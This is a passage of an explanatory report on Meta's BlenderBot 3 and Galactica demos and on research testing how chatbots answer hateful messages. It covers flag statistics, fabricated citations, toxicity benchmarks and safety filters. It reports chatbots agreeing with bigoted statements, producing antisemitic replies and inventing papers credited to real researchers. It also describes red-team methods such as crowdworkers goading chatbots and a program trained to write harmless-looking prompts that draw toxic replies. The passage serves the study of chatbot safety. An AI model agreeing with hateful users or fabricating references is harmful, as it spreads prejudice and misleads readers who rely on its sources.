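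"Overrepresented among America's super rich" sounds more like an article than a chat message, so BlenderBot 3 may have copied it from a web page. The website's classifier was trained on attacks in Wikipedia comments and on crowdworkers' attempts to write or provoke offensive messages, and a stereotype phrased in statistical terms doesn't look much like those. Even if the user had asked about Jews and money, the stereotype still came from the model or the web.

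BlenderBot 3's conflicting views of Zuckerberg suggest that the questions or the search results influenced its answers. If the model had learned a firm opinion of him in training, its answers should have been more consistent. The web has plenty of both praise and abuse for Zuckerberg, and Meyer thought the answer depended on who was asking.

The plumber persona probably came from the fine-tuning. In some of the crowdworkers' conversations, each speaker played a character with a short description, and the model had learned to talk the same way. Shuster and colleagues warned that BlenderBot 3 could seem sentient because it mimicked messages written by people.

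Meta later produced better evidence on how much the users contributed. In their 2023 analysis of the demo's conversations, Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and standard otherwise, a cutoff they admitted was fairly arbitrary. Paid raters judged a sample of the replies and found 2.4 percent inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59 percent in standard ones.

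Xu and colleagues inferred that most unsafe replies came from adversarial conversations, in which users goaded the chatbot or were abusive themselves. They were right, but standard conversations contained more than twice as many replies overall. Applying the raters' percentages to all the replies gives about 19,000 inappropriate ones in adversarial conversations and nearly 12,000 in standard ones. Hostile users made the problem worse, but BlenderBot 3 would still have produced more than a third of its inappropriate replies without them.

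### 0.11 percent of 260,000

On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who managed fundamental AI research at Meta, responded in a note that the company added to its launch announcement, Meta AI (2022). She wrote that users had flagged 0.11 percent of replies as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off topic. The feedback came from 25 percent of participants and covered "260K bot messages". Pineau gave the number of conversations separately, as 70,000.

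Pineau's low percentage and Horwitz's screenshots can both be accurate. If 260,000 is the number of replies, users flagged about 286 of them as inappropriate. Five or six examples were enough for the news reports about an antisemitic chatbot, and if one in 20 of the flagged replies had been posted on Twitter, there would have been about 14 screenshots by Monday. The same figures give about 3,500 nonsensical replies, and the plumber example may have been one of them.

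The total of 260,000 replies seems low. It is fewer than four per conversation, while the conversations Xu and colleagues analysed had about 12 each. Perhaps the first visitors left quickly, or perhaps Pineau counted only the replies seen by the quarter of participants who gave feedback. The number of flagged replies is about 286 either way, because people who gave no feedback flagged nothing.

Meta was careless about denominators elsewhere in the announcement. It wrote that "1.1 percent of users" flagged replies as incorrect or nonsensical in the earlier trial, but in the technical paper 1.1 percent is a share of replies. If 1.1 percent of replies are nonsensical, about one user in eight will get at least one such reply in a conversation of 12 replies.

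The share of replies that were flagged fell from 0.16 percent in the trial to 0.11 percent after the launch, but this is weak evidence that BlenderBot 3 had improved. The trial figure is based on about 15 flagged replies, and at the lower rate Meta would have expected about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Replies that nobody flagged

Before chatting, users had to accept a pledge, quoted by the technology site Input, to report offensive replies. Most never reported anything. By 17 November, 31 percent of users had given at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only 19 percent of conversations contained one.

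To check whether users had seen objectionable replies without flagging them, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge replies, with three people reading each one and the majority deciding. Users had flagged 0.10 percent of about 2.76 million replies as inappropriate, very close to Pineau's figure. The crowdworkers judged 1.1 percent inappropriate, about 11 times the users' rate. At the crowdworkers' rate, the 260,000 replies in Pineau's note would have included nearly 2,900 inappropriate ones instead of 286.

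Users missed most of the replies that the raters objected to, and many of the flags they did submit were doubtful. The raters thought 46 percent of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate were good. Some users may have been joking or have pressed the wrong button, and others were probably offended by something the raters didn't mind.

Replies that agree with a hateful user are the most worrying ones to miss, and someone who writes that Jews control the banks and gets a friendly reply has no reason to flag it. The data fit this suspicion rather well. Raters found inappropriate replies four times as common in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, yet users flagged almost the same share of replies, 0.104 percent in adversarial conversations and 0.099 percent in standard ones. Flags therefore seem least reliable in adversarial conversations, where inappropriate replies were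 more common.

The percentages also don't measure how bad a reply was. A tactless joke and a lie about rabbis each count as one inappropriate reply. "Trump is still president" would probably have gone under "Nonsensical / Incorrect", along with mistakes about film dates. The 0.11 percent figure is the rate at which users reported rudeness of any kind, so anyone who wants to know how often BlenderBot 3 was antisemitic would have to read the conversations.

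The buttons also couldn't record why people gave no feedback. Meta studied users' experience of the demo separately in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023).

### Whether the demo had to be public

Pineau found some replies "painful" to see, but thought public demos were important for building robust systems and for closing the gap between a research chatbot and a product. She also argued that progress depends on the participation of "a wide and diverse community". Shuster and colleagues had given a more specific reason for public demos, that paid crowdworkers are a poor substitute for ordinary users.

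Xu and colleagues found good evidence for this. The website's safety classifier scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 at spotting unsafe messages in four existing datasets, three of them from crowdworkers, but only 51 on messages from the demo. The comparison is slightly unfair, because any bad reply in the demo's data had already got past this classifier. Still, Meta would have had trouble discovering the problem with crowdworkers alone.

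Meyer contrasted Meta's attitude with Microsoft's swift withdrawal of Tay and found Pineau's defence "fair enough", since few people would want a company to put such a chatbot into a finished product. He objected more to the demo's restriction to people in the United States. The restriction probably saved Meta legal trouble in countries such as Germany, where he lives and where the authorities take Holocaust denial seriously. But a chatbot that learns only from Americans may adopt American assumptions, which conflicts with Pineau's appeal to diversity.

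The pledge was awkward for the research too, because users had to agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose, while Meta wanted to learn how to handle people who do. About 30 percent of participants had hostile or toxic conversations anyway. The pledge may have deterred careful testers more than trolls, who would have ignored it. It also made the bad publicity look partly like the users' fault, though Pineau did not blame them in her note.

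It is harder to say whether Meta needed so many people. If it wanted 1,000 inappropriate replies to learn from, it would have needed about 90,000 replies at the raters' rate of 1.1 percent, or some 7,500 conversations. Meta could have got these from a larger version of its advertised trial, but it would have had to pay people to read every reply. If it relied on users' flags instead, and kept only those the raters agreed with, it would have needed about 1.8 million replies. Opening the demo to every adult in the country was a cheap way to get that many. Pineau was right that Meta needed real conversations, but it could have collected fewer and paid more people to read them.

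A smaller trial would also have exposed fewer people to the chatbot's antisemitic replies, but Meta would have faced much less scrutiny. Horwitz could try the chatbot himself because it was public, and outside researchers can check Meta's percentages because the company released the conversations.

Meta let anyone download the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, but required researchers to apply for the largest one because Shuster and colleagues expected the potential for misuse to grow with size. Someone with a copy of the model could run it without the website's filters.

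### How long the demo stayed up

Meta kept the demo online after the first weekend, though its changes over the following weeks are poorly documented. Pineau promised to use the conversations to improve BlenderBot 3 but listed no fixes. Meta could have added words to the keyword list overnight, but changing the model meant retraining it. Shuster and colleagues had written that nobody should put a retrained model online before studying how the new data affected its safety. Meta published the results of that work in 2023, with an updated model called BlenderBot 3x.

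The demo was still collecting conversations after 17 November 2022. Meta does not seem to have announced when it closed BlenderBot 3 to the public, or why. In September 2025, Shuster and colleagues' project page still linked to a "live demo", but research pages often keep such links long after they stop working.

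## Galactica: benchmark scores against what the public found

Meta published no log of the Galactica demo like the one for BlenderBot 3. The evidence is a technical paper, in which Galactica usually outscored competing models, and whatever users posted from the website before Meta closed it.

### What went into the model

Taylor and colleagues trained five versions of Galactica, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters, none of them a chatbot. The demo website opened on 15 November 2022. Visitors typed a title or a question and got back a document with references. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) quotes the site's description of Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe".

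Scientific papers made up 83 percent of the training text. Most news reports repeated the figure of 48 million papers, which is a little misleading because about 40 million were only abstracts, though most of the words came from the full papers. The rest of the text was mainly academic code, Wikipedia, textbooks and databases of molecules and proteins. Web pages made up 1 percent. The collection totaled 106 billion tokens, compared with about 180 billion for OPT-175B, and the model was trained on it roughly four times over.

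Taylor and colleagues wanted to know whether careful selection could make up for having less text. They dropped entire fields from the Semantic Scholar collection, one of their largest sources, over "quality concerns". These fields included psychology, sociology, history, economics and political science. They also dropped journals whose papers averaged less than one citation. The filters must have removed some bad scholarship, but also much of the research on prejudice. Galactica probably learned about racism mostly from Wikipedia and medical papers.

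The approach worked rather well on scientific tasks. Given only the names of 434 well-known equations, the largest Galactica model wrote 68.2 percent of the equations correctly, compared with 49.0 percent for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

### Tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness

Taylor and colleagues concluded that Galactica was "significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models". They relied on four standard tests.

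CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, and one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. Researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without having it generate any text, and count how often the more stereotyped one gets the higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50 percent. StereoSet is similar but adds an unrelated sentence to each example, so that a model can't score well by giving sensible and nonsensical sentences the same probability.

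RealToxicityPrompts tests text that the model writes itself, though only in short passages. Taylor and colleagues gave Galactica the openings of 5,000 texts and had it continue each one 25 times, writing 20 tokens, or about a sentence, each time. An automatic classifier then scored the continuations for toxicity. Galactica's toxicity scores were well below those of the other models, even when the opening was already toxic.

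TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Taylor and colleagues used the multiple-choice version.

| Test | Ideal score | Galactica | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all categories | 50 | 60.5 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 50 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sexual orientation | 50 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
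| StereoSet, combined score | 100 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 100 | 26 | Not given | 21 |

Taylor and colleagues think Galactica did better because OPT's training data included Reddit, while Galactica was trained on scientific papers, which contain fewer stereotypes. That seems plausible, but Galactica didn't do better in every category. Its worst category was sexual orientation, and on age it did worse than both of the other models.

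Galactica scored better on TruthfulQA than the models it was compared with, but it still got about three questions in four wrong. Taylor and colleagues admitted that this score was low. Because Galactica's training text was carefully chosen, they inferred that poor training text can't be the only reason language models do badly on the test. That inference was fair, and the result was an early sign that training a model on good papers would not guarantee that its statements were true.

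### The citation tests

Meta advertised references as one of Galactica's main features, so the paper's citation tests are closer to what users did with the website. In two of them, the model had to name the paper that introduced a given idea. In the third, it was given passages from real papers, cut off just before a citation, and had to supply the reference the original author had used. Taylor and colleagues compared Galactica with two kinds of search engine, one that matched keywords and one trained to match meanings.

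| What Galactica had to cite | Number of items | Galactica (% right) | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source of a machine learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9 | 30.9 | 27.6 |
| The source of a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1 | 17.3 | 11.8 |
| The missing reference in a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 |

Taylor and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models could become a valuable way to explore the literature. Galactica easily beat both search engines, but it failed to supply the original reference for nearly two thirds of the real passages. Some of its wrong answers may have been good papers that the original author did not cite, so the 36.6 percent score probably slightly understates its performance.

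The comparison leaves out how each system fails. When a search engine fails, it still returns a real paper, which the user can open and see is no use, whereas Galactica could return a paper that did not exist. An appendix to the Galactica paper gives figures for this from an experiment with a smaller version of the model (6.7 billion parameters) on 1,705 machine learning methods. The table there sorts the results by how often papers in the collection cited the right source.

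| Citations of the right paper | Right paper (%) | Real but wrong paper (%) | Nonexistent paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 31.7 | 54.5 |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0 | 41.2 | 15.8 |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6 | 27.1 | 8.3 |
| 500 or more | 78.6 | 21.4 | 0.0 |

When the correct answer was a rarely cited paper, this version invented a reference more than half the time. On a similar test with datasets instead of methods, the figure was 62.5 percent. The largest Galactica got more citations right and so presumably invented fewer, but it was the same kind of system. Meta had therefore measured the problem that ended the demo and published the results about 40 pages into its paper.

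An example of Galactica's writing in the same appendix contains the sort of mistakes users would soon complain about, and readers who didn't know the field would miss them. In a survey of self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled data, Galactica cites "Caruana, 2017" for multi-task learning, but Rich Caruana's well-known paper on the subject appeared in 1997. The survey also presents multi-task learning as a form of self-supervised learning, although it normally relies on labelled data.

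### What users got from the demo

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and posted the results on 17 November. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a thread quoted by Vice. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that one of his queries returned a nonexistent paper and GitHub repository credited to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher.

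The two researchers who wrote about Galactica for The Conversation had similar trouble when they asked it to explain technical ideas from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They pointed out that an explanation is useless if only an expert can tell whether it is correct. The academic blog jill/txt shows a milder failure, a research plan generated by Galactica with predictions that there will be a lot of literature on one topic and that literature on another may be hard to find. The blogger supposed this wasn't wrong, but said it was the kind of thing a new master's student might write.

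Scientists checking their own fields gave Galactica a much harder test than the benchmark did, which may help explain why Black wrote "in all cases" about a model that got over half of the machine learning sources right. Specialists tend to ask about their specialities, where the relevant papers often have few citations, and Galactica was most likely to get those papers wrong. According to the model's description page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hallucination is a particular problem for "less popular and less cited scientific concepts". The examples that Taylor and colleagues give from their first citation test are ResNet and ImageNet, which nearly everyone in machine learning has cited.

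Many other users were trying to make Galactica look silly. Voicebot's *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) mentions a denial of global warming, a claim that 29 is the highest prime number and texts about land squids. Somebody got an encyclopedia entry on a nonexistent research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Ars Technica reports that users could get authoritative-sounding articles from racist prompts just as easily.

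There is less evidence that Galactica wrote hateful articles than that it invented papers. The Conversation mentions hate speech, citing other critics, but Voicebot wrote that Galactica had avoided the "descent into racism and bigotry" usual for open chatbots. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people tried to get hateful articles from Galactica, or how often they succeeded.

Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* found that the website's content filter blocked requests about "racism" and "AIDS". Users who typed these words got a message reminding them that this was a scientific language model. According to Voicebot, the filter also blocked a request for an article on naked mole rats but allowed one for bomb-making instructions. The mole rat refusal suggests that the filter used a list of forbidden words that included "naked". Such a filter would block legitimate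 research on racism or AIDS and miss racist requests that avoided the listed words.

### How Galactica invented a paper

Galactica never looked anything up, so the reference to Pumarola must have come from the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of the text. Nobody has published a record of the calculation, but the steps are fairly clear from how Meta trained the model.

Each citation in the training text consisted of a special opening marker, the paper's title, the first author's surname and a closing marker. The correct entry for ResNet, an image recognition method, is "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He". After producing an opening marker, the model predicted a title one word at a time until an author's name became more likely than another title word.

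If the text so far is about building 3D models of people from photographs, "3D" is a likely first word for the title of a citation, because many titles on the subject start that way. "Human" is likely after "3D", and "Pose", "Shape" and "Body" are all reasonable after "Human". Each word fits the ones before it, and the result may be a plausible title that no real paper has. The most likely surname to follow it belongs to somebody who has published on the subject, so a real researcher gets the credit. A GitHub address is even easier to make up, since it usually consists of an account name and an abbreviation of the title.

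The same procedure can give a correct reference, depending on how strongly the training text favours each word. If the model gives each correct word of a real ten-word title a probability of 99 percent, and picks words according to their probabilities, it will reproduce the whole title about nine times in ten. At 80 percent, it will succeed about one time in ten, and the other nine titles will look just as good. A paper with 500 citations appears so often in the training text that the words of its title are nearly certain, whereas the title of a paper with one citation resembles hundreds of others, and the model switches from one to another partway through.

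Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, explained in his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022) that training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text it was trained on, and a model that makes up facts can do well at that. Training did not penalise Galactica for inventing a paper's title if the words were typical of titles.

Taylor and colleagues had tried identifying each paper by a code of letters and numbers instead of its title. This nearly eliminated invented references, whose share fell from 54.5 percent to 3.5 percent for papers with a single citation. But the model then picked the right paper only 1.8 percent of the time, and in almost every other case it cited a different real paper. They chose titles because titles gave more correct answers.

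Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, distinguishes "ghost references", which cite works that don't exist, from unfaithful citations, which cite real works that don't support the claim. He expected systems that retrieve documents before writing to reduce or even eliminate ghost references. Unfaithful citations are harder to deal with because someone has to read the cited paper.

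Meta could have caught many of the made-up papers without redesigning the model. The team had built an index of all the references, including their titles, to run the keyword search engine in its citation tests. The website could have looked up each predicted title in that index and marked any it didn't find. Some real papers would have been missing from the index, and the check wouldn't have caught false statements in the text, but it would probably have exposed the paper credited to Pumarola before Black did.

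### Why the good scores and the bad articles are compatible

None of the bias or toxicity tests had Galactica write the kind of text that the website's users requested. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet compare prewritten sentences. RealToxicityPrompts stops after 20 tokens, which is too short to develop an argument, and its classifier detects rude or abusive language. An encyclopedia entry that calmly recommends eating glass would pass, and a racist essay in the style of a journal article might too. Galactica could therefore score as less toxic than OPT on this measure and still write such an essay on request.

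Who chooses the prompts also matters. Taylor and colleagues drew their 5,000 openings at random from a collection that predated Galactica. Users of the website wrote their own, tried again after seeing the output, and shared the worst results. A low average score on randomly drawn prompts is weak evidence of how bad the output could get when users wrote their own.

This explanation largely fits BlenderBot 3, whose inappropriate replies made up about 1 percent of the total. It fits Galactica less well, because users didn't need much luck to get a bad article. After the title "The benefits of eating crushed glass", the most likely next sentence names a benefit. Real articles match their titles, and a model that has learned to imitate them will write articles that do the same, even if nothing in its training text recommends eating glass. When a user enters a false idea as a title, the model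 adds the tone, section headings and references of a real article.

Training on a clean collection of papers may even have made this worse. Galactica was trained almost entirely on scholarly writing, and a racist argument in the form of a literature review looks like a scholar's work, whereas someone who reads the same argument on Reddit can see where it comes from. The Conversation adds that published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, a tendency the model could also learn.

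The paper's own results on fabrication hardly contradict what users found. Galactica scored low on TruthfulQA and missed citations, and the appendix included papers it had invented. The paper mostly compared Galactica with other language models and with search engines, and Galactica did well by that standard, but a scientist who wants a reference cares more about whether the cited paper exists.

### The demo closes

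On Thursday, 17 November, Papers with Code, a Meta-affiliated website that had worked on Galactica, thanked people for their feedback in a tweet and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". It gave no reason. When MIT Technology Review asked Meta for one, the company pointed to the tweet.

The tweet added that the models were still available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the paper's results. But anyone could still download them, including somebody planning to mass-produce fake papers, and a downloaded copy presumably lacked the website's content filter.

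### The argument between Yann LeCun and the critics

Black worried mostly about what would happen to the text after it left the website. The Decoder's *Danger to science* reports his prediction of an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which researchers receive citations for papers they never wrote and other authors copy those citations into their own papers. The site hinted that the model could hallucinate, but Black thought this was not enough because nobody could take the text back once it was out.

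Chirag Shah, who studies search engines at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea of getting knowledge from a language model. According to an MIT Technology Review article, reposted by Impressive Design as *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), he argued that these models capture only patterns in strings of words, so they can't work as advertised, however impressive the demonstration. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the same university, compared the demo to a game in which you write half a sentence and let autocomplete finish the story. His main complaint, according to a report reposted by World Culture Pictorial, was that Meta had presented such a thing as a source of facts.

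Shah's criticism is a little too sweeping. Using only patterns in strings of words, Galactica could usually name the right paper when the paper was famous, and its accuracy on real passages rose from 7.1 percent for the smallest model to 36.6 percent for the largest. But he was right that the demonstration looked more impressive than it should have, because invented references looked the same as correct ones.

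Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users. After the pause he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", adding, "Happy?" He also argued more seriously, in Ng's summary, that the widespread misuse people had feared from language models for some time had largely not happened.

"Misuse" is a fair description of the crushed glass article, since whoever requested it knew that eating glass is bad for you, and nobody was deceived. It doesn't describe Black's requests or those reported in The Conversation, which were for scientific text on scientific subjects, as the website invited. TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022) notes that the developers had presented Galactica as able to find citations and summarise the literature, and its first lesson is to be careful how you present a model.

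Taylor and colleagues were more cautious in the paper than Meta was on the website. They wrote that Galactica still favoured popular papers and so "likely requires augmentation before being used in a production environment", and that developing a way to verify a model's output was "critical". They also used Galactica to suggest missing citations and to help with the abstract and conclusion. This was sensible because they knew the subject well enough to throw out the nonsense, but the website offered the same tool to students, who might not.

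Ng found the research impressive and thought the researchers deserved less abuse, but he would have preferred Meta to assess the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also suspected that people were harder on Galactica because they distrusted Meta. Stability AI had released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, with few safeguards and faced little criticism. Ng didn't think the harsher treatment of Meta was necessarily unfair, since a company's record matters and a large company can get far more people to use a new product.

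His suggestion of a limited trial is a good one for Galactica, whose faults were so common that Black found them in a handful of queries. Meta needed a great many conversations to collect BlenderBot 3's worst replies, which were much rarer. Twenty scientists, each spending an afternoon asking Galactica about their own work, would almost certainly have found the faults that Meta learned about after the public release.

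A year later, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, wrote on X that his small team had been overstretched and had released a raw language model without enough checks. The team had wanted to see what scientists would ask and had not thought of the site as a product, though he accepted that it looked like one. He still defended the research, and much of the team's work went into Meta's next models. He thought the fears about fake science had been ridiculous, because Galactica had been available for download for a year and had done no damage.

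That may well be true of Galactica, which few people used after the demo closed, but the same can't be said of language models in general. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's demo (VentureBeat, 2023), and models that write fluent references soon became widely available. Fortune (2026) reported in January that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. A few weeks earlier, GPTZero had found 50 fabricated citations that peer reviewers had missed in papers under review for another conference, ICLR.

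The conference organisers said that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a paper and asked for a formatted reference. This is almost exactly the task in Galactica's citation tests. The authors were apparently careless rather than malicious, so LeCun's talk of misuse and the fear of mass-produced fraud don't describe them very well. Black's prediction that false references would spread from AI text into real papers was much closer to what happened. ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check its submissions for references to papers that don't exist.

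## Laboratory tests of how chatbots answer hateful messages

Galactica did well on a toxicity test that had it continue other people's sentences. A chatbot also has to reply to people, and a friendly reply to a hateful message can be worse than a rude one. Researchers were building tests of how chatbots reply to hateful messages before BlenderBot 3 existed. The chatbots they tested did not change during testing, so earlier testers could not have taught them to give bad replies.

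### Starting it, agreeing with it and giving dangerous advice

Dinan and colleagues divide unsafe replies into three kinds. In the instigator effect, which they also call the Tay effect, the system itself produces harmful content. In the yea-sayer effect, as in Lee Luda's conversation about feminism, the system agrees with a harmful message or otherwise answers it badly. In the impostor effect, the system gives advice that could hurt someone who follows it.

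Their example of the impostor effect comes from an earlier study of voice assistants. A participant told Apple's Siri about taking an opioid painkiller and asked how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking until then was fine. The study's researchers rated the potential harm as death.

"Tay effect" is a slightly unfair name, since hostile users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. Tay's answer about Ricky Gervais is a better example of the effect. Galactica's article on eating crushed glass comes closest to the impostor effect, although the person who requested it was presumably not seeking advice.

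Dinan and colleagues wrote automatic tests for the first two effects and ran them on five systems: two sizes of the first BlenderBot; DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit; GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model; and Kuki, which works mostly from hand-written rules, as ALICE did. Each system replied to 180 inputs of each of four kinds. The tests then checked the replies with a word list, a safety classifier and Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. Meta later used these tests on BlenderBot 3 under the name Safety Bench.

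| Replies flagged by at least one tool (%) | Crowdworkers' small talk | Ordinary tweets | Unsafe messages | Attempts to goad a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 1.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.8 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| DialoGPT | 8.9 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Kuki | 6.1 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |

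The small BlenderBot gave two flagged replies to small talk from crowdworkers told to be pleasant, and 30 when tweets replaced the small talk. This supports Meta's later argument that conversations with paid workers are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave in public.

The figures in the last column are probably much too low. Human judges in an earlier study read the larger BlenderBot's replies to the same 180 conversations and objected to 81 of them, while the tools flagged only 42. The comparison is rough because the two teams generated the replies separately, but the tools also missed many unsafe messages in a check on 500 other messages. The classifier found 49 percent of the unsafe ones, Perspective 35 percent and the word list 7 percent. The classifier also wrongly flagged some safe messages, such as "I'm more of a whiskey guy."

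The Kuki replies that all three tools flagged often just repeated part of the user's message. Tay's "repeat after me" function had the same weakness, but Tay published the result.

For the yea-sayer test, Dinan and colleagues wrote 510 statements that attached an insulting adjective to a social group. They tried to detect agreement in three ways, and the results conflicted. 76 percent of DialoGPT's replies had a positive tone, which suggests agreement, but 96 percent contained a negative word such as "don't", which suggests disagreement. A classifier that read each reply together with the statement found 72 percent offensive. The results conflicted because over half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase common on Reddit, and went on to agree with the insult.

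Each insult came in three wordings, and small changes in wording often changed the reply. The larger BlenderBot replied "I know, right?" when told that women are "usually" foolish, but mildly disagreed when the statement began with "I think". The classifier gave that model's replies to all three wordings the same label only 57 percent of the time. A screenshot of a chatbot agreeing with a bigot is therefore weak evidence that it would agree consistently. This sensitivity to wording may also help explain why BlenderBot 3 both praised and insulted Mark Zuckerberg.

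Three of the researchers also labelled 75 replies by hand. They mostly agreed on which ones affirmed the insult, but decided that this was the wrong thing to measure, because a reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" does not affirm the insult but is still a weak answer to a racist remark.

There was no test for the impostor effect. Dinan and colleagues thought developers should detect requests for medical or emergency help and give an answer written by an expert, but in 2021 they knew of no open-source tool for detecting them.

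### Filters, cleaner data and trained-in avoidance

The human judgments come from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, in which Xu and colleagues compared ways of preventing bad replies. They paid crowdworkers to provoke offensive replies from chatbots and collected 5,784 conversations. The workers did better once the instructions told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing. Xu and colleagues used most of the conversations to train a new classifier and kept some for testing. Three people judged each reply in the test.

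| Version of the first BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | Acceptable replies to goading (%) | Changes of subject in ordinary chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.0 | Not applicable |
| Trained-in avoidance | 75.6 | 0.0 |
| Earlier safety classifier | 78.2 | 4.9 |
| Improved safety classifier | 87.2 | 2.6 |
| Classifier also trained on the goading conversations | 94.4 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6 | 4.8 |

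Training the classifier on attacks against chatbots made the system safer and reduced needless interruptions. People found this version about as engaging as the unprotected one. The topic filter, which avoided subjects such as politics and religion, improved safety by only 2.2 percentage points and interrupted ordinary conversations far more often.

Xu and colleagues wanted to train the model itself to change the subject because anyone who downloads a model can leave off a separate filter. They ran a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flagged the user's message or the reply, replaced the reply with a change of subject. The model learned to change the subject, but less reliably than a filter did. Meta reached the same conclusion when it built BlenderBot 3.

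Cleaning the training text helped too. When a smaller model was trained on uncleaned text, a classifier flagged 15.9 percent of its replies to Reddit conversations. Removing individual flagged exchanges lowered this to 5.8 percent and kept 70 percent of the text. Removing everything by frequent offenders kept only 30 percent of the text, yet the classifier still flagged 11.1 percent of replies, apparently because many otherwise civil people are occasionally offensive. After fine-tuning on crowdworkers' conversations, the rates were similar, at 6.8 percent for the first method and 6.4 percent for the second.

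Blocking words reduced flagged replies only slightly, from 10.0 percent to 9.1 or 7.9 percent depending on the list, because the model could write offensive replies using only permitted words. Scatter Lab's list of banned words had the same limitation.

The 94.4 percent is optimistic because the test conversations came from the same exercise as the training conversations. BlenderBot 3's classifier did much worse on messages from its public demo. "Acceptable" was also a low standard. When a user called old people gross, the unprotected BlenderBot agreed, while the filtered version suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan, which was harmless but did not contradict the user.

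### Toxic replies to non-toxic prompts

BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate replies even in conversations that Meta classed as standard, so hostile users can't be the whole explanation. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale in *Why So Toxic?* (2022). They took a million comments from 4chan's /pol/ board, whose users had provoked Tay, and another million from Reddit. They sent each comment as a single message to the smallest BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a larger model fine-tuned on tweets, and used Perspective to score both the prompts and the replies.

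When prompted with 4chan comments, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 11 percent of toxic prompts and 7 percent of non-toxic ones. Because most of the prompts were non-toxic, non-toxic prompts accounted for 62 percent of its toxic replies. TwitterBot's replies depended more on whether the prompt was toxic. It gave toxic replies to 15 percent of toxic prompts and 4 percent of non-toxic ones, and non-toxic prompts accounted for 38 percent of its toxic replies. With Reddit comments, only about 0.5 to 1.5 percent of exchanges paired a non-toxic prompt with a toxic reply.

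"Non-toxic" here means only that Perspective scored the comment below 0.5, so a politely worded racist comment can count as non-toxic. Many of the prompts that drew toxic replies mentioned race, gender or politics, and an unusually large number were questions. Luda's users had also drawn toxic replies with a question that contained no rude words, when they asked why it disliked lesbians.

Perspective also often mislabeled individual replies. When three of the researchers checked a sample, they considered only 53 percent of the texts it had marked as toxic to be toxic, and it had marked only 64 percent of the texts they considered toxic. It missed a remark that no Black person is successful but flagged one telling someone they looked silly. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the overall rates may still be roughly right.

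Si and colleagues then trained a program to write harmless-looking prompts that tended to draw toxic replies. It worked on three chatbots they hadn't used to build it, though on no more than 11 percent of attempts. A safety filter cut the rate to below 4 percent for all three, but Si and colleagues considered the loss of usefulness serious because people who ask innocent questions get no proper answer. Xu and colleagues had found no such loss, but they had measured it in ordinary chat, and a filter that never interrupts ordinary chat may still refuse many questions about politics.

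### Atrocity denial and antisemitism in newer models

These chatbots are long out of date, and recent studies give newer models harder tasks. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested historical events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote an accurate account and a revisionist one, a distorted version that a government or political movement has promoted. They had models write about every event in 11 formats, including a newspaper article, a museum label and a social media post. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each text was closer to the accurate account.

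| Texts not closer to the accurate account (%) | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
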